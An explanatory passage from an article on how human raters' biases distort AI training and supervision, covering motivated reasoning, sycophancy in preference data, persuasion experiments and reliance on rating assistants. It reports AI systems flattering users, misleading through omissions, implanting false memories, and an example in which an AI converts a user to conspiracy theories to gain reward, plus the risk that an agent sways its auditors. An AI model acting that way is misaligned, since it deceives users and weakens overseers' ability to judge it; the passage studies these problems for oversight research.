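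People can also explain conflicting information without doubting its source. *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* asked participants (119 in the first experiment) to explain information that conflicted with their beliefs. Even when they had cues about which source to trust, they sometimes came up with another hypothesis that allowed both pieces of information to be true. For instance, a rater might decide that the houses in the report must have been unusually well insulated.

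Gershman says it is unresolved whether people are rational in this way, and notes that motivated reasoning could also explain many of the findings he discusses. But the two accounts have different implications for a rater who reads a citation she disagrees with.

If Kunda is right, a rater's wishes determine how closely she examines a source. She will examine an unwelcome source closely and let a welcome one pass, so developers should try to strengthen her wish to be accurate. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements showed less bias, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. Developers who want raters to explain their ratings should therefore tell them before they read the answer. This doesn't always help, since in another experiment people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information.

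If Gershman is right, the effect of a contrary citation depends on how sure the rater is and how far she already trusts the source. Each one multiplies the odds on her belief by one minus her trust in the source. A rater who is 90 per cent sure (odds of 9 to 1) would need four independent sources that she half trusts, or one that she trusts 90 per cent, to conclude that she is probably wrong. She should also trust a source less after it contradicts her, and so give a lower rating to the next answer that cites it, even on a subject where she has no opinion.

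Researchers could test the two accounts against each other by studying people who hold a belief they wish were false. Suppose that a rater with a bad knee is sure it needs surgery but hopes she is wrong. The answer she is rating cites a study, from a journal she has never heard of, in which exercise worked as well as surgery. Kunda's account suggests that she will accept the study easily, while Gershman's suggests that she will doubt it.

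### Expecting the agent to be right

Raters also have beliefs about the agent. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, here that the AI system is probably right.

In the first of their two studies, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, discussed the question with a language model, and then gave new estimates. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four questions right. After the conversations, the probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from about 53 to 81 per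 cent. Their accuracy also rose, to 71 per cent, but remained below the model's 75 per cent.

Half the participants had first read arguments the model wrote for both answers. This did not make them significantly more accurate overall, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

The second study gave participants more time, higher pay and internet access. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned at least $840. For each question, a participant gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes searching the web and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right three-quarters of the time. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

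Participants with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without looking anything up would have been right 75 per cent of the time. In signal detection theory, that person has a sensitivity of zero, because she approves bad answers at the same rate as good ones.

Searching the web made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, whose participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even though a wrong answer can contain many true statements.

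Another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 gets wrong are ones on which the web misleads people too, so participants would have drifted towards the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's. To test this, other people would have to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Ten people did work without AI, and their average accuracy was also 73 per cent. But two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, better than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. With only ten people and this much variation, the comparison cannot settle whether the explanation is right.

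Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the data from Bowman's experiment, in which people working with a dialogue agent did better than either people or the agent alone. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the agent. Perhaps many of them answered the questions they knew and deferred to the agent on the rest. That strategy would raise their scores without any skill at judging the agent's claims, and it would stop working once the agent knew everything they knew.

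A rater who spends months rating an agent that is usually right will come to believe that it is, even if nobody tells her. Developers can hide the agent's answer until she has written down her own. Recchia's participants wrote down an estimate at the start of each question, but this did not stop them from deferring afterwards.

### Answers that agree with the rater

Early work on RLHF found evidence that raters reward sycophancy, an agent's tendency to say what a person believes or wants to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed preference data of the kind that developers use to train reward models, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

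Later experiments concern advice, where agreement is harder to recognise as an error. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. Across eleven language models, an average of 51 per cent of responses told the poster that they were not at fault.

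The researchers then ran two experiments on how people rate such replies. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute of this kind, imagined being the person asking, and saw either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, though it had made them less inclined to mend the relationship. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

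All these participants rated replies that took their own side, or the side of someone they were pretending to be. Hired raters often read conversations between an agent and somebody else, and they may react differently. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed hired raters two replies to a user's opinion, one rewritten to be more agreeable. The raters chose the agreeable reply only about half the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of researchers used different questions and Bharadwaj's team asked for flattery that was not excessive. If it holds up, ratings from users who have just been agreed with, such as the clicks that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, will favour sycophancy more than ratings from outsiders.

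Replacing people with AI systems may not solve this. In Bharadwaj's experiment, three language models from 2024 and 2025 acted as raters and chose the agreeable replies roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

### Length, format and tone

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: sycophancy, length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon and vagueness. To isolate each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, because rewriting may change the answer in other ways. For each feature, they made 100 pairs, had three people judge each pair, and took the majority choice. They then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same large collection of preference data.

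People mostly disliked padding and jargon. They chose the longer version 33.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.1 per cent for the reward models, and the version with more jargon 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent. But people favoured lists about as much as the reward models did, and the models chose the more structured version nine times in ten. The reward models also chose vague answers about 61 per cent of the time. Three of the researchers judged the vague answers because the questions required specialist knowledge, and their choices differed from the models' more than half the time.

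The preference data may help explain why reward models, which are supposed to predict what people prefer, differ from people here. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, its raters chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with real knowledge, so a rater who chooses the more knowledgeable answer also chooses the one with more jargon. The reward model learns only which answer won. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the features were also easier to notice in their controlled pairs, where little else differed.

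Training on raters' choices can therefore lead a reward model to give higher scores for something the raters dislike. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected this by training the reward models on extra pairs in which they had added more of the unwanted feature to the losing answer. The average disagreement between the models and people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but it rose slightly for sycophancy and structure.

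These raters worked under good conditions. They had passed a qualifying test, could judge at most three pairs per study, and had to write a detailed justification for every choice. Requirements of this last kind reduced bias in the experiments Kunda reviews. Raters who hurry through hundreds of answers may well tolerate more padding.

A confident tone is more dangerous than jargon because it affects how people judge the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness. Raters had to look for factual errors, not choose the more enjoyable answer, and they noticed fewer errors in the assertive answers than they should have.

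### Separating truth from agreement

A rater may approve a true answer because she judged it correctly or because it matched what she already thought. Kunda points out that researchers can detect this kind of bias only if they compare people with opposite goals who judge the same message, or people with the same goal who judge opposite messages. In a crossed design, researchers make both comparisons by recruiting people on each side of a factual question and showing everyone the same true and false answers.

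Suppose that an experiment like this produced the following approval rates.

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who hold the true belief | 90% | 20% |
| Raters who hold the false belief | 55% | 60% |

The effect of truth is the average approval of true answers minus the average approval of false ones:

$$\frac{90 + 55}{2} - \frac{20 + 60}{2} = 32.5$$

The effect of matching beliefs is the average approval of answers that agree with the rater minus the average approval of those that don't:

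$$\frac{90 + 60}{2} - \frac{20 + 55}{2} = 37.5$$

Raters in this example respond to truth, but slightly more to agreement. An experiment with only the first group would have found a gap of 70 points between true and false answers and made the raters look excellent, while one with only the second group would have found a gap of minus five points.

The 5-point difference between the two effects equals the difference between the second group's approval of false answers (60 per cent) and true ones (55 per cent). It is hard to measure because it depends on only two of the four figures. With 100 independent ratings for each figure, each effect has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is small enough to show that both exist. But the margin on the difference is about 14 points, and the researchers would need around 750 ratings for each figure to be fairly sure that agreement matters more than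 truth.

Raters who hold a true belief may rate a true answer highly because they know more about the subject, rather than because the answer matches their belief. Researchers can reduce this problem by using two sets of topics, chosen so that each group of raters is mistaken about one set. They should ask about beliefs well before the experiment, among other questions, since raters who have just stated an opinion may want to stay consistent with it. The true and false answers should also be equally long and worded with equal confidence.

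We cannot tell from this design why agreement matters, because Kunda's and Gershman's accounts both predict that it will. Researchers could repeat the experiment, telling a random half of the raters beforehand that they must justify their ratings. If that shrinks the effect of agreement, wanting to be right probably contributed to it.

A developer could use the results to choose a panel. In the invented case, the panel approves true answers more often than false ones unless more than 93 per cent of its members hold the false belief. Recruiting people on both sides would therefore protect against most one-sided errors, but not against a misconception that almost everyone shares.

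### When raters disagree about values

The true and false columns in the table above don't apply to an answer about whether a joke about religion is acceptable. On a question like this, a rater who approves the answer that matches her values may be doing what the developer wanted. Treating every difference between raters as error would remove real disagreement from the data.

Two datasets let researchers study this disagreement. For part of DICES (2023), Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people in the United States judge whether the same 350 conversations with a chatbot were safe. Most projects collect only a few judgements of each conversation, too few to tell whether the public is divided or one rater was careless. With 123, researchers can distinguish the two and check whether judgements differ by characteristics such as age or ethnicity.

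For PRISM (2024), Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and score their replies. They found that a developer's choice of whom to ask affects which models rank highest. Participants largely chose what to talk about, so some differences in their scores reflect different conversations, whereas in DICES everyone judged the same conversations. But a developer who supplies all the conversations may miss the subjects on which people disagree most.

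Ratings can show how raters' values differ only if the answers differ in the values they express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. If an agent writes four candidate answers that all express the same values, a rater who rejects those values still has to choose one, and her choice will depend on something else, such as length.

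Many disputed ratings mix facts and values. Suppose two raters mark down an answer that recommends a night-time curfew for teenagers. One thinks curfews don't reduce crime, and the other thinks they are unfair even if they do. Good evidence that curfews reduce crime should change the first rating but not the second. Developers could ask raters to judge the factual claim and the recommendation separately, and run the crossed design on the factual claim.

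Both accounts of stubborn belief predict a way this test can fail. The first rater may think curfews don't work *because* she finds them unfair, or she may distrust the researchers who say they work. Her rating won't change either, so her factual error would look like a difference in values.

### Whether to average the ratings

The case for averaging ratings is strongest when raters' mistakes are random. Averaging is also practical, because an agent has to give some answer and most raters judge too few answers for a developer to learn their individual preferences. Counting everyone equally seems fair, too.

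An average rating may not match any rater's opinion. If half the raters give an answer seven points out of seven and the other half give it one, it averages four, the same as an answer everyone finds mediocre. Training can make this worse by amplifying small majorities. If 55 per cent of raters prefer a blunt answer, the agent may end up being blunt nearly every time, including with the 45 per cent who prefer a gentle one.

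With more than two answers, a reward model can rank one answer first when most raters prefer another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that a reward model trained on comparisons from people with different preferences in effect ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often raters prefer it to the others. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that her partner is unfaithful. Answer A advises telling her, B sets out the considerations, and C advises silence. Sixty per cent of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 per cent prefer B to C and C to A. B gets the highest Borda score because every rater prefers it to C, although 60 per cent prefer A to B.

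| Answer | Share preferring it to each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A (tell her) | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B (considerations) | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C (say nothing) | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

If raters see all three pairs equally often, the reward model will score B highest, although 60 per cent of them prefer A. Some people would welcome this, since nobody ranks B last and 40 per cent rank A last. But if the agent never writes C, A scores highest. This is harder to defend, because the agent's advice about infidelity then depends on whether it also writes an answer that almost nobody wants.

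Developers can instead keep the ratings separate and decide openly how to combine them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) trained a model to predict how individual raters would judge an item, then let users choose the mix of raters whose predicted verdicts would count. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14 per cent of the outcomes. The method needs many ratings from each kind of person, and its predictions are likely to be worst for groups with few raters. It also does not protect against the biases described above. If most of a jury holds a false belief, its verdict on the facts will still be wrong, so developers still need gold labels for questions with factual answers.

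## How a conversation changes the person who rates it

A conversation with an agent can change a rater's beliefs and preferences before she gives her rating. Someone judging a single answer can compare it with what she already thought, but in a conversation the first reply affects what she believes, what she asks next and what she hopes to hear.

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a man testing an agent for its developer wants to remove the wall between his kitchen and living room. He thinks there is an even chance that the wall holds up the floor above, and he asks the agent how to tell. The agent replies that a wall running parallel to the floor joists usually carries no load. This is true, but some of these walls, including his, support a beam or another wall. He finds that the joists run parallel to his wall and is now 90 per cent sure that he can take it down.

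Because he believes this, he sees no reason to ask whether he needs a structural engineer. He asks how to demolish a wall, and the agent gives clear, accurate instructions. They make the job seem manageable, and he starts to look forward to doing it himself at the weekend. At the start of the conversation he would have welcomed advice to see an engineer, but now it would annoy him.

He rates the conversation as very helpful. An omission in one reply misled him, as happened to the homeowner who asked about heat pumps, and it also kept him from asking the question that would have exposed it. After training on ratings like his, the agent gives such replies more often, and other users go through the same steps and approve of the replies too. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user in a similar loop, but only her belief changed, while this man's questions and wishes changed as well.

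When DeepMind collected preferences for Sparrow, raters' early choices also influenced what they judged later, because each reply they picked became part of the conversation. They picked the user's lines too, from options that a language model wrote.

### What Sparrow's raters thought before and after

The Sparrow project directly recorded one kind of change of mind. Raters who had wanted evidence saw a reply without any, and in 51 per cent of cases they decided that evidence was not needed. Only about 44 of the 631 replies analysed fell into this group, so there were roughly 22 changes of mind, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 66 per cent.

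It is also unclear how many of these changes the replies caused. Glaese and colleagues attribute some of the remaining disagreements to mistakes by the raters. A rater who made a mistake the first time might have answered differently the second time regardless of the reply, and because the analysis starts from cases where rater and agent disagreed, every reversal counts as a move to the agent's side. The two questions also differed. Before seeing the reply, raters said whether the AI should search the internet to support its response. Afterwards, if the reply came without evidence, they said whether quoting facts from the internet could support it. If the agent had declined to give medical advice, a rater could answer yes to the first question and no to the second without changing her mind.

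Participants also rated the agent's trustworthiness after conversations in which they had asked it factual questions, on a seven-step scale from "very untrustworthy" to "very trustworthy". They gave one of the top two ratings to 69 per cent of their conversations with Sparrow and 54 per cent of those with the version that could not search. The researchers who checked such conversations for truth rated 82 per cent of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true.

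These figures do not show that people trusted Sparrow slightly less than it deserved. Participants gave each conversation a single rating, while the researchers checked individual replies against outside sources and dropped those they were unsure about. The cut-offs are also arbitrary, since the 82 per cent includes replies judged "mostly true" but the 69 per cent excludes conversations rated "somewhat trustworthy".

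Even on matching scales, average trust and average truth could not show whether people trusted the right replies. If 100 people each received one reply, 82 of the replies were true and 69 people trusted theirs, the trusted replies could include all 18 false ones or none of them. Researchers would need to compare trust and truth in each conversation.

Comparing the two versions of the agent on the same measure is fairer. The version that could search scored 15 points higher on trust and 19 points higher on truth. But participants could see its sources, so they may have trusted it more because of the quotations rather than the truth of its replies. Each participant talked to both versions in random order, which balances the effect of the first conversation on the rating of the second.

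### How far AI conversations move beliefs

Nobody measured what Sparrow's users believed about the subjects they discussed, but Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) measured beliefs in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model instructed to talk them out of it, while others talked to it about something unrelated. In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who discussed the theory, and the researchers found no significant change over the next two months.

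These figures come from the original article, which has since needed correction because the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding error added stray rows to the published data. *Science*, which published the article, issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a summary from the journal's publisher, the researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and *Science* was evaluating them. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20 per cent.

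Other experiments support the result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments. In *Just the facts*, researchers tested eight variations of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the effect also appears when people think the AI system is a human. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found the same effect for theories that have circulated for centuries.

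The effect was smaller for theories about recent events. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. A conversation lowered their confidence in these theories by about seven points on the same 100-point scale.

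Strongly held beliefs can therefore change, but usually not by much. In the original figures for Costello's first study, 27 per cent of those who discussed their conspiracy theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, so nearly three-quarters still leaned towards it or were undecided. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only about six points. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports on a combined analysis of many earlier studies, which also found modest reductions.

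Costello and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because standard rebuttals did not address each believer's own evidence. Gershman's account explains why this could matter. If contrary evidence mostly leads believers to trust the source less or to explain the evidence away, an AI system that can answer each explanation as it comes up leaves them fewer ways to keep the belief. Costello and colleagues also found larger effects among people with more trust in generative AI and in institutions, as Gershman's account would predict.

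In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchange text messages with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rate their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered cash prizes for success.

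| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 to 14 |
| AI systems limited to human speed and length | about 10 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. The AI systems' advantage was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. In another experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so the conversations changed people's behaviour as well as their stated opinions.

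The experiments show that conversations can change people's views, but not that they lead people into error, because the policies had no right answer. The AI systems also had instructions to persuade, which a dialogue agent answering questions does not. But if raters reward conversations that leave them convinced, training may teach an agent to persuade without anyone asking for it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a badly trained AI system could influence the people who audit it.

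### Whether true claims persuade better

Supervision depends on true replies persuading raters more than false ones do. Most of these experiments can't test whether they do, because the AI system argued for only one side. In Costello's experiment, the system argued against conspiracy theories. Its success shows that good evidence can persuade people, but bad evidence might have worked just as well.

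*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a worrying 2025 finding by Hackenburg's group that the most persuasive models and prompts produced less accurate claims. The 2026 paper also reports an experiment in which a chatbot persuaded people although 95.7 per cent of its claims passed a test of accuracy. That chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the chatbots in the 2025 study did on average. The experiment used one model at one point in time, but it suggests that newer models can be persuasive without giving up accuracy, though not that accuracy makes them persuasive.

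People may respond mainly to the amount of information. Hackenburg's AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and lost their whole advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to human speed and length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports in its review of earlier studies that, in the 2025 study, fact-rich replies mattered more than personalisation or larger models, though other researchers have found that tailoring a message to someone's personality does help. Six replies of 294 words contain about 1,760 words, far more than anyone could check in a 14-minute conversation. If people give some weight to each claim they cannot check, an agent can move them with false claims as well as true ones.

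One experiment varied accuracy at random, although it tested memory rather than belief. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний*, a news report in Russian, describes how 180 people read an article and then, in four of five groups, either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. In one summary group and one chatbot group, the AI mixed in false information. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most details that were not in the article and the fewest that were. The misleading summary had a much weaker effect, and that effect could have been due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a conversation can distort the memories a rater would use to check it.

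A direct test would use factual questions with known answers and randomly assign an agent to argue for the true or the false answer. Suppose that arguing for the truth moved people 12 points towards it, and arguing for the falsehood moved them 10 points away. People would benefit from talking to an agent that was usually right. But their final beliefs would depend almost entirely on which side the agent took, so ratings based on those beliefs would give the developer little evidence of whether the agent was right.

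### Whose judgement counts

A gold label can settle whether the man was right to think his wall was safe to remove. It cannot settle whether he should have wanted to spend his weekend demolishing it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of a person an agent should satisfy when the agent itself can change what the person wants. They describe the person at time $t$ by a state $\theta_t$, which covers beliefs, preferences and emotions, and give each state its own scores for the agent's actions. If the person scores each action as it happens, the agent's total over $H$ steps is

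$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

where $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ is the score that the person in state $\theta_t$ gives to the action $a_t$.

In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows him some, he becomes a believer who wants more. The first time costs the system 100 points, because the original Bob is still giving the score. Each later time earns 100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns

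$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

This is positive whenever there are more than two steps, so the best strategy is to convert him.

One remedy is to keep using the original Bob's scores, replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$ throughout, so that the system leaves him alone. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when developers recorded his preferences, the system would show him more of them at every step, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he first uses a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot served those first preferences, it would encourage the patterns even if he was about to question them.

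Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each one either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that in many situations the best action is to do nothing. It is also impossible to identify bad influence from the scores alone, because the same scores might result from good teaching if the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a beginner dislikes at first and later loves.

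Asking a person to rate an agent after the conversation can favour an agent that changed him. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a relationship, and they rated that advice more highly. Some of them may have wanted a reconciliation before the conversation. But judging the agent by what people wanted beforehand penalises an agent that taught them something. For example, if the agent had told the man with the wall the truth, he should have changed his mind about doing the work himself.

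Developers can weaken the incentive to change people by rewarding one reply at a time. DeepMind did this with Sparrow, which earned a score for each statement and nothing extra for approval later in the conversation. In the example of Bob, an agent rewarded for only one step loses 100 points by converting him and gains nothing. Carroll and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because short horizons can create other incentives to influence people. A rater also judges a reply after reading it, so even a single reply can win her approval by changing her mind.

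### Measuring the change

Researchers can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation. The first answer lets them distinguish people the agent convinced from people who already held the belief. For example, they could show homeowners the plans of a house, ask how likely it is that a wall can be safely removed, let them consult the agent, and ask again. If an engineer has marked the wall as load-bearing, the researchers can also tell whether the homeowners' estimates became more accurate.

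Asking participants a question before the conversation can itself affect how they answer it afterward. Researchers can check for this by skipping the first question for a random half of participants and comparing the two halves' final answers.

Beliefs can also shift between two measurements for reasons unrelated to what the agent said. Costello and colleagues kept only people whose first rating was at or above the midpoint, so anyone who had clicked too high by accident would tend to give a lower rating the second time. Belief in the control groups fell by 1 per cent in their first study and 3 per cent in the second. The effect of the conversation is the change in the group that had it minus the change in the control group:

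$$(\text{after}_T - \text{before}_T) - (\text{after}_C - \text{before}_C)$$

Here $T$ is the group that discussed the subject and $C$ is the group that had the control conversation. If belief that the wall is safe to remove rises from 50 to 80 per cent in $T$ and from 50 to 55 per cent in $C$, discussing the subject accounts for 25 percentage points of the rise in $T$.

An unrelated control conversation rules out the effects of chatting with an AI system and of answering the same question twice. To learn whether people changed their minds because of the information or the conversation, researchers need a third group that gets the information without the conversation. In the experiments that New Atlas describes, this group read a fact sheet with 15 cited items, and the chatbot was about five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. The chatbot also tailored its arguments to each person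 and asked them questions, so there are still several possible reasons for the difference.

A delayed second rating shows whether a change lasts. Costello and colleagues contacted their participants again after ten days and after two months. In the first study, 14 per cent did not reply, and those who drop out may be the ones who changed their minds back. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation assuming that every missing person had returned to their original belief, and still found a difference of 12.7 points. But false beliefs can last as well as true ones, so a delayed rating must also be checked against a gold label. A delay may also make ratings more accurate if raters learn in the meantime how things turned out, though the man with the wall might learn too late.

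Researchers can also ask people who took no part in a conversation to rate its transcript. DeepMind did this when it compared general and specific rules. These raters had not chosen the questions, had no stake in the answers and had not tried to trick the agent. If researchers decide at random who talks and who reads, any difference between the two groups' ratings comes from taking part.

Readers of a transcript can still be misled by what it leaves out. Someone who reads the conversation about the wall learns the same incomplete rule about joists and may think the man was right to go ahead. Researchers could ask a structural engineer to read it. They could also stop ordinary readers just before the man's second question and ask them to write down what he should ask next, since those readers would not yet have followed him in no longer worrying about the floor above.

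## Giving raters evidence and AI assistance

If an agent says that a wall running parallel to the joists usually carries no load, a rater can judge the claim more easily when she sees its source. DeepMind therefore had Sparrow show a quotation from the web beside its factual answers. Developers can also give raters a rating assistant to look for evidence, point out flaws or propose a verdict. The assistant may have information the rater lacks, but she then has to judge its advice as well as the agent's answer.

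### Supported and plausible answers

When Sparrow showed evidence, raters judged whether its reply was plausible (reasonable, on topic and possibly true) and whether the evidence supported it. The form explained the second question as "the evidence convinces you that the answer is correct". Glaese and colleagues report that raters said yes to both questions for 78 per cent of the replies in which the best version of Sparrow showed evidence, compared with 61 per cent for the original model when it always searched. Sparrow showed evidence for 84 per cent of the replies that raters thought needed it, so only about two-thirds of those replies (0.84 × 0.78) came with evidence that convinced the raters.

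The score also depends on the questions. A version of Sparrow that always searched scored 54 per cent on questions that DeepMind had used to test an earlier agent.

A supported answer can still be false. Raters did not have to check any other source, so a false claim passed if the quoted page made the same mistake. DeepMind did not block web forums or study how trustworthy Sparrow's sources were. Each quotation also came from a single page and was at most about 500 characters long. If a home-improvement site gave the rule about joists and listed the exceptions in the next paragraph, the quotation might stop before the exceptions, and a rater following her instructions could still say that it supported the reply.

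Sparrow's method of choosing replies could make this worse. The best version wrote eight candidate replies, four of them based on different search results, and showed the one that the reward models scored highest. One of those models had learned partly from raters' verdicts on whether evidence supported an answer. If three search results say that a herbal remedy does nothing and the fourth says confidently that it works, Sparrow may show the reply based on the fourth, and the rater never sees the other results. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not account for evidence combined from many sources.

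Rating whether a quoted source supports an answer still helps catch claims that the source contradicts or never mentions, and raters can do it without researching the subject. To test how well these ratings indicate truth, researchers could show raters false answers based on real quotations, either taken from unreliable pages or cut off before an important qualification, and count how many the raters call supported.

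### Following the assistant too much or too little

Over-reliance means following a rating assistant when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. A rater's overall accuracy does not distinguish between them, since someone who copies a good assistant scores well without catching any of its mistakes.

Jain and colleagues measure under-reliance by how often raters give the wrong verdict when the assistant is right. To measure over-reliance, they take the items the assistant got wrong and check whether raters with its help do worse than raters without it. The comparison with unassisted raters matters because these items may be hard for everyone, so errors alone wouldn't show that raters relied too much on the assistant.

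Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed measures that follow one person's change of mind. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions. Each person judges an item alone, sees the advice and judges again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the items that the person first got wrong and the assistant got right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse:

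$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong judgements she corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong judgements followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right judgements she kept after wrong advice}}{\text{right judgements followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose a rater judges 100 answers alone and gets 60 right. The assistant gives right advice on 30 of her 40 mistakes and wrong advice on 10 of the 60 she got right, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. If she corrects 24 of the 30 mistakes, her RAIR is 80 per cent. If she keeps only 4 of the 10 correct judgements, her RSR is 40 per cent. She then finishes with 78 right, fewer than the assistant's 80. If she had kept 8 of the 10, she would have finished with 82, more than the assistant.

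*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also describes a simpler measure, the agreement fraction, which is the share of a person's final decisions that match the system's. It can mislead because it includes cases in which the person would have reached the same verdict alone. RAIR and RSR are better measures, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes them as one of three main approaches and reports that research on whether any of the three is valid across different fields remains limited.

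In several experiments, explanations mainly made people follow an assistant's advice more, rather than helping them see when it was wrong. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, reports that explanations in Schemmer's experiment affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Each effect could plausibly be as small as about 1 per cent or as large as 25 per cent or more.

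A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem to have made people readier to accept advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting more advice raises accuracy as long as most of it is good.

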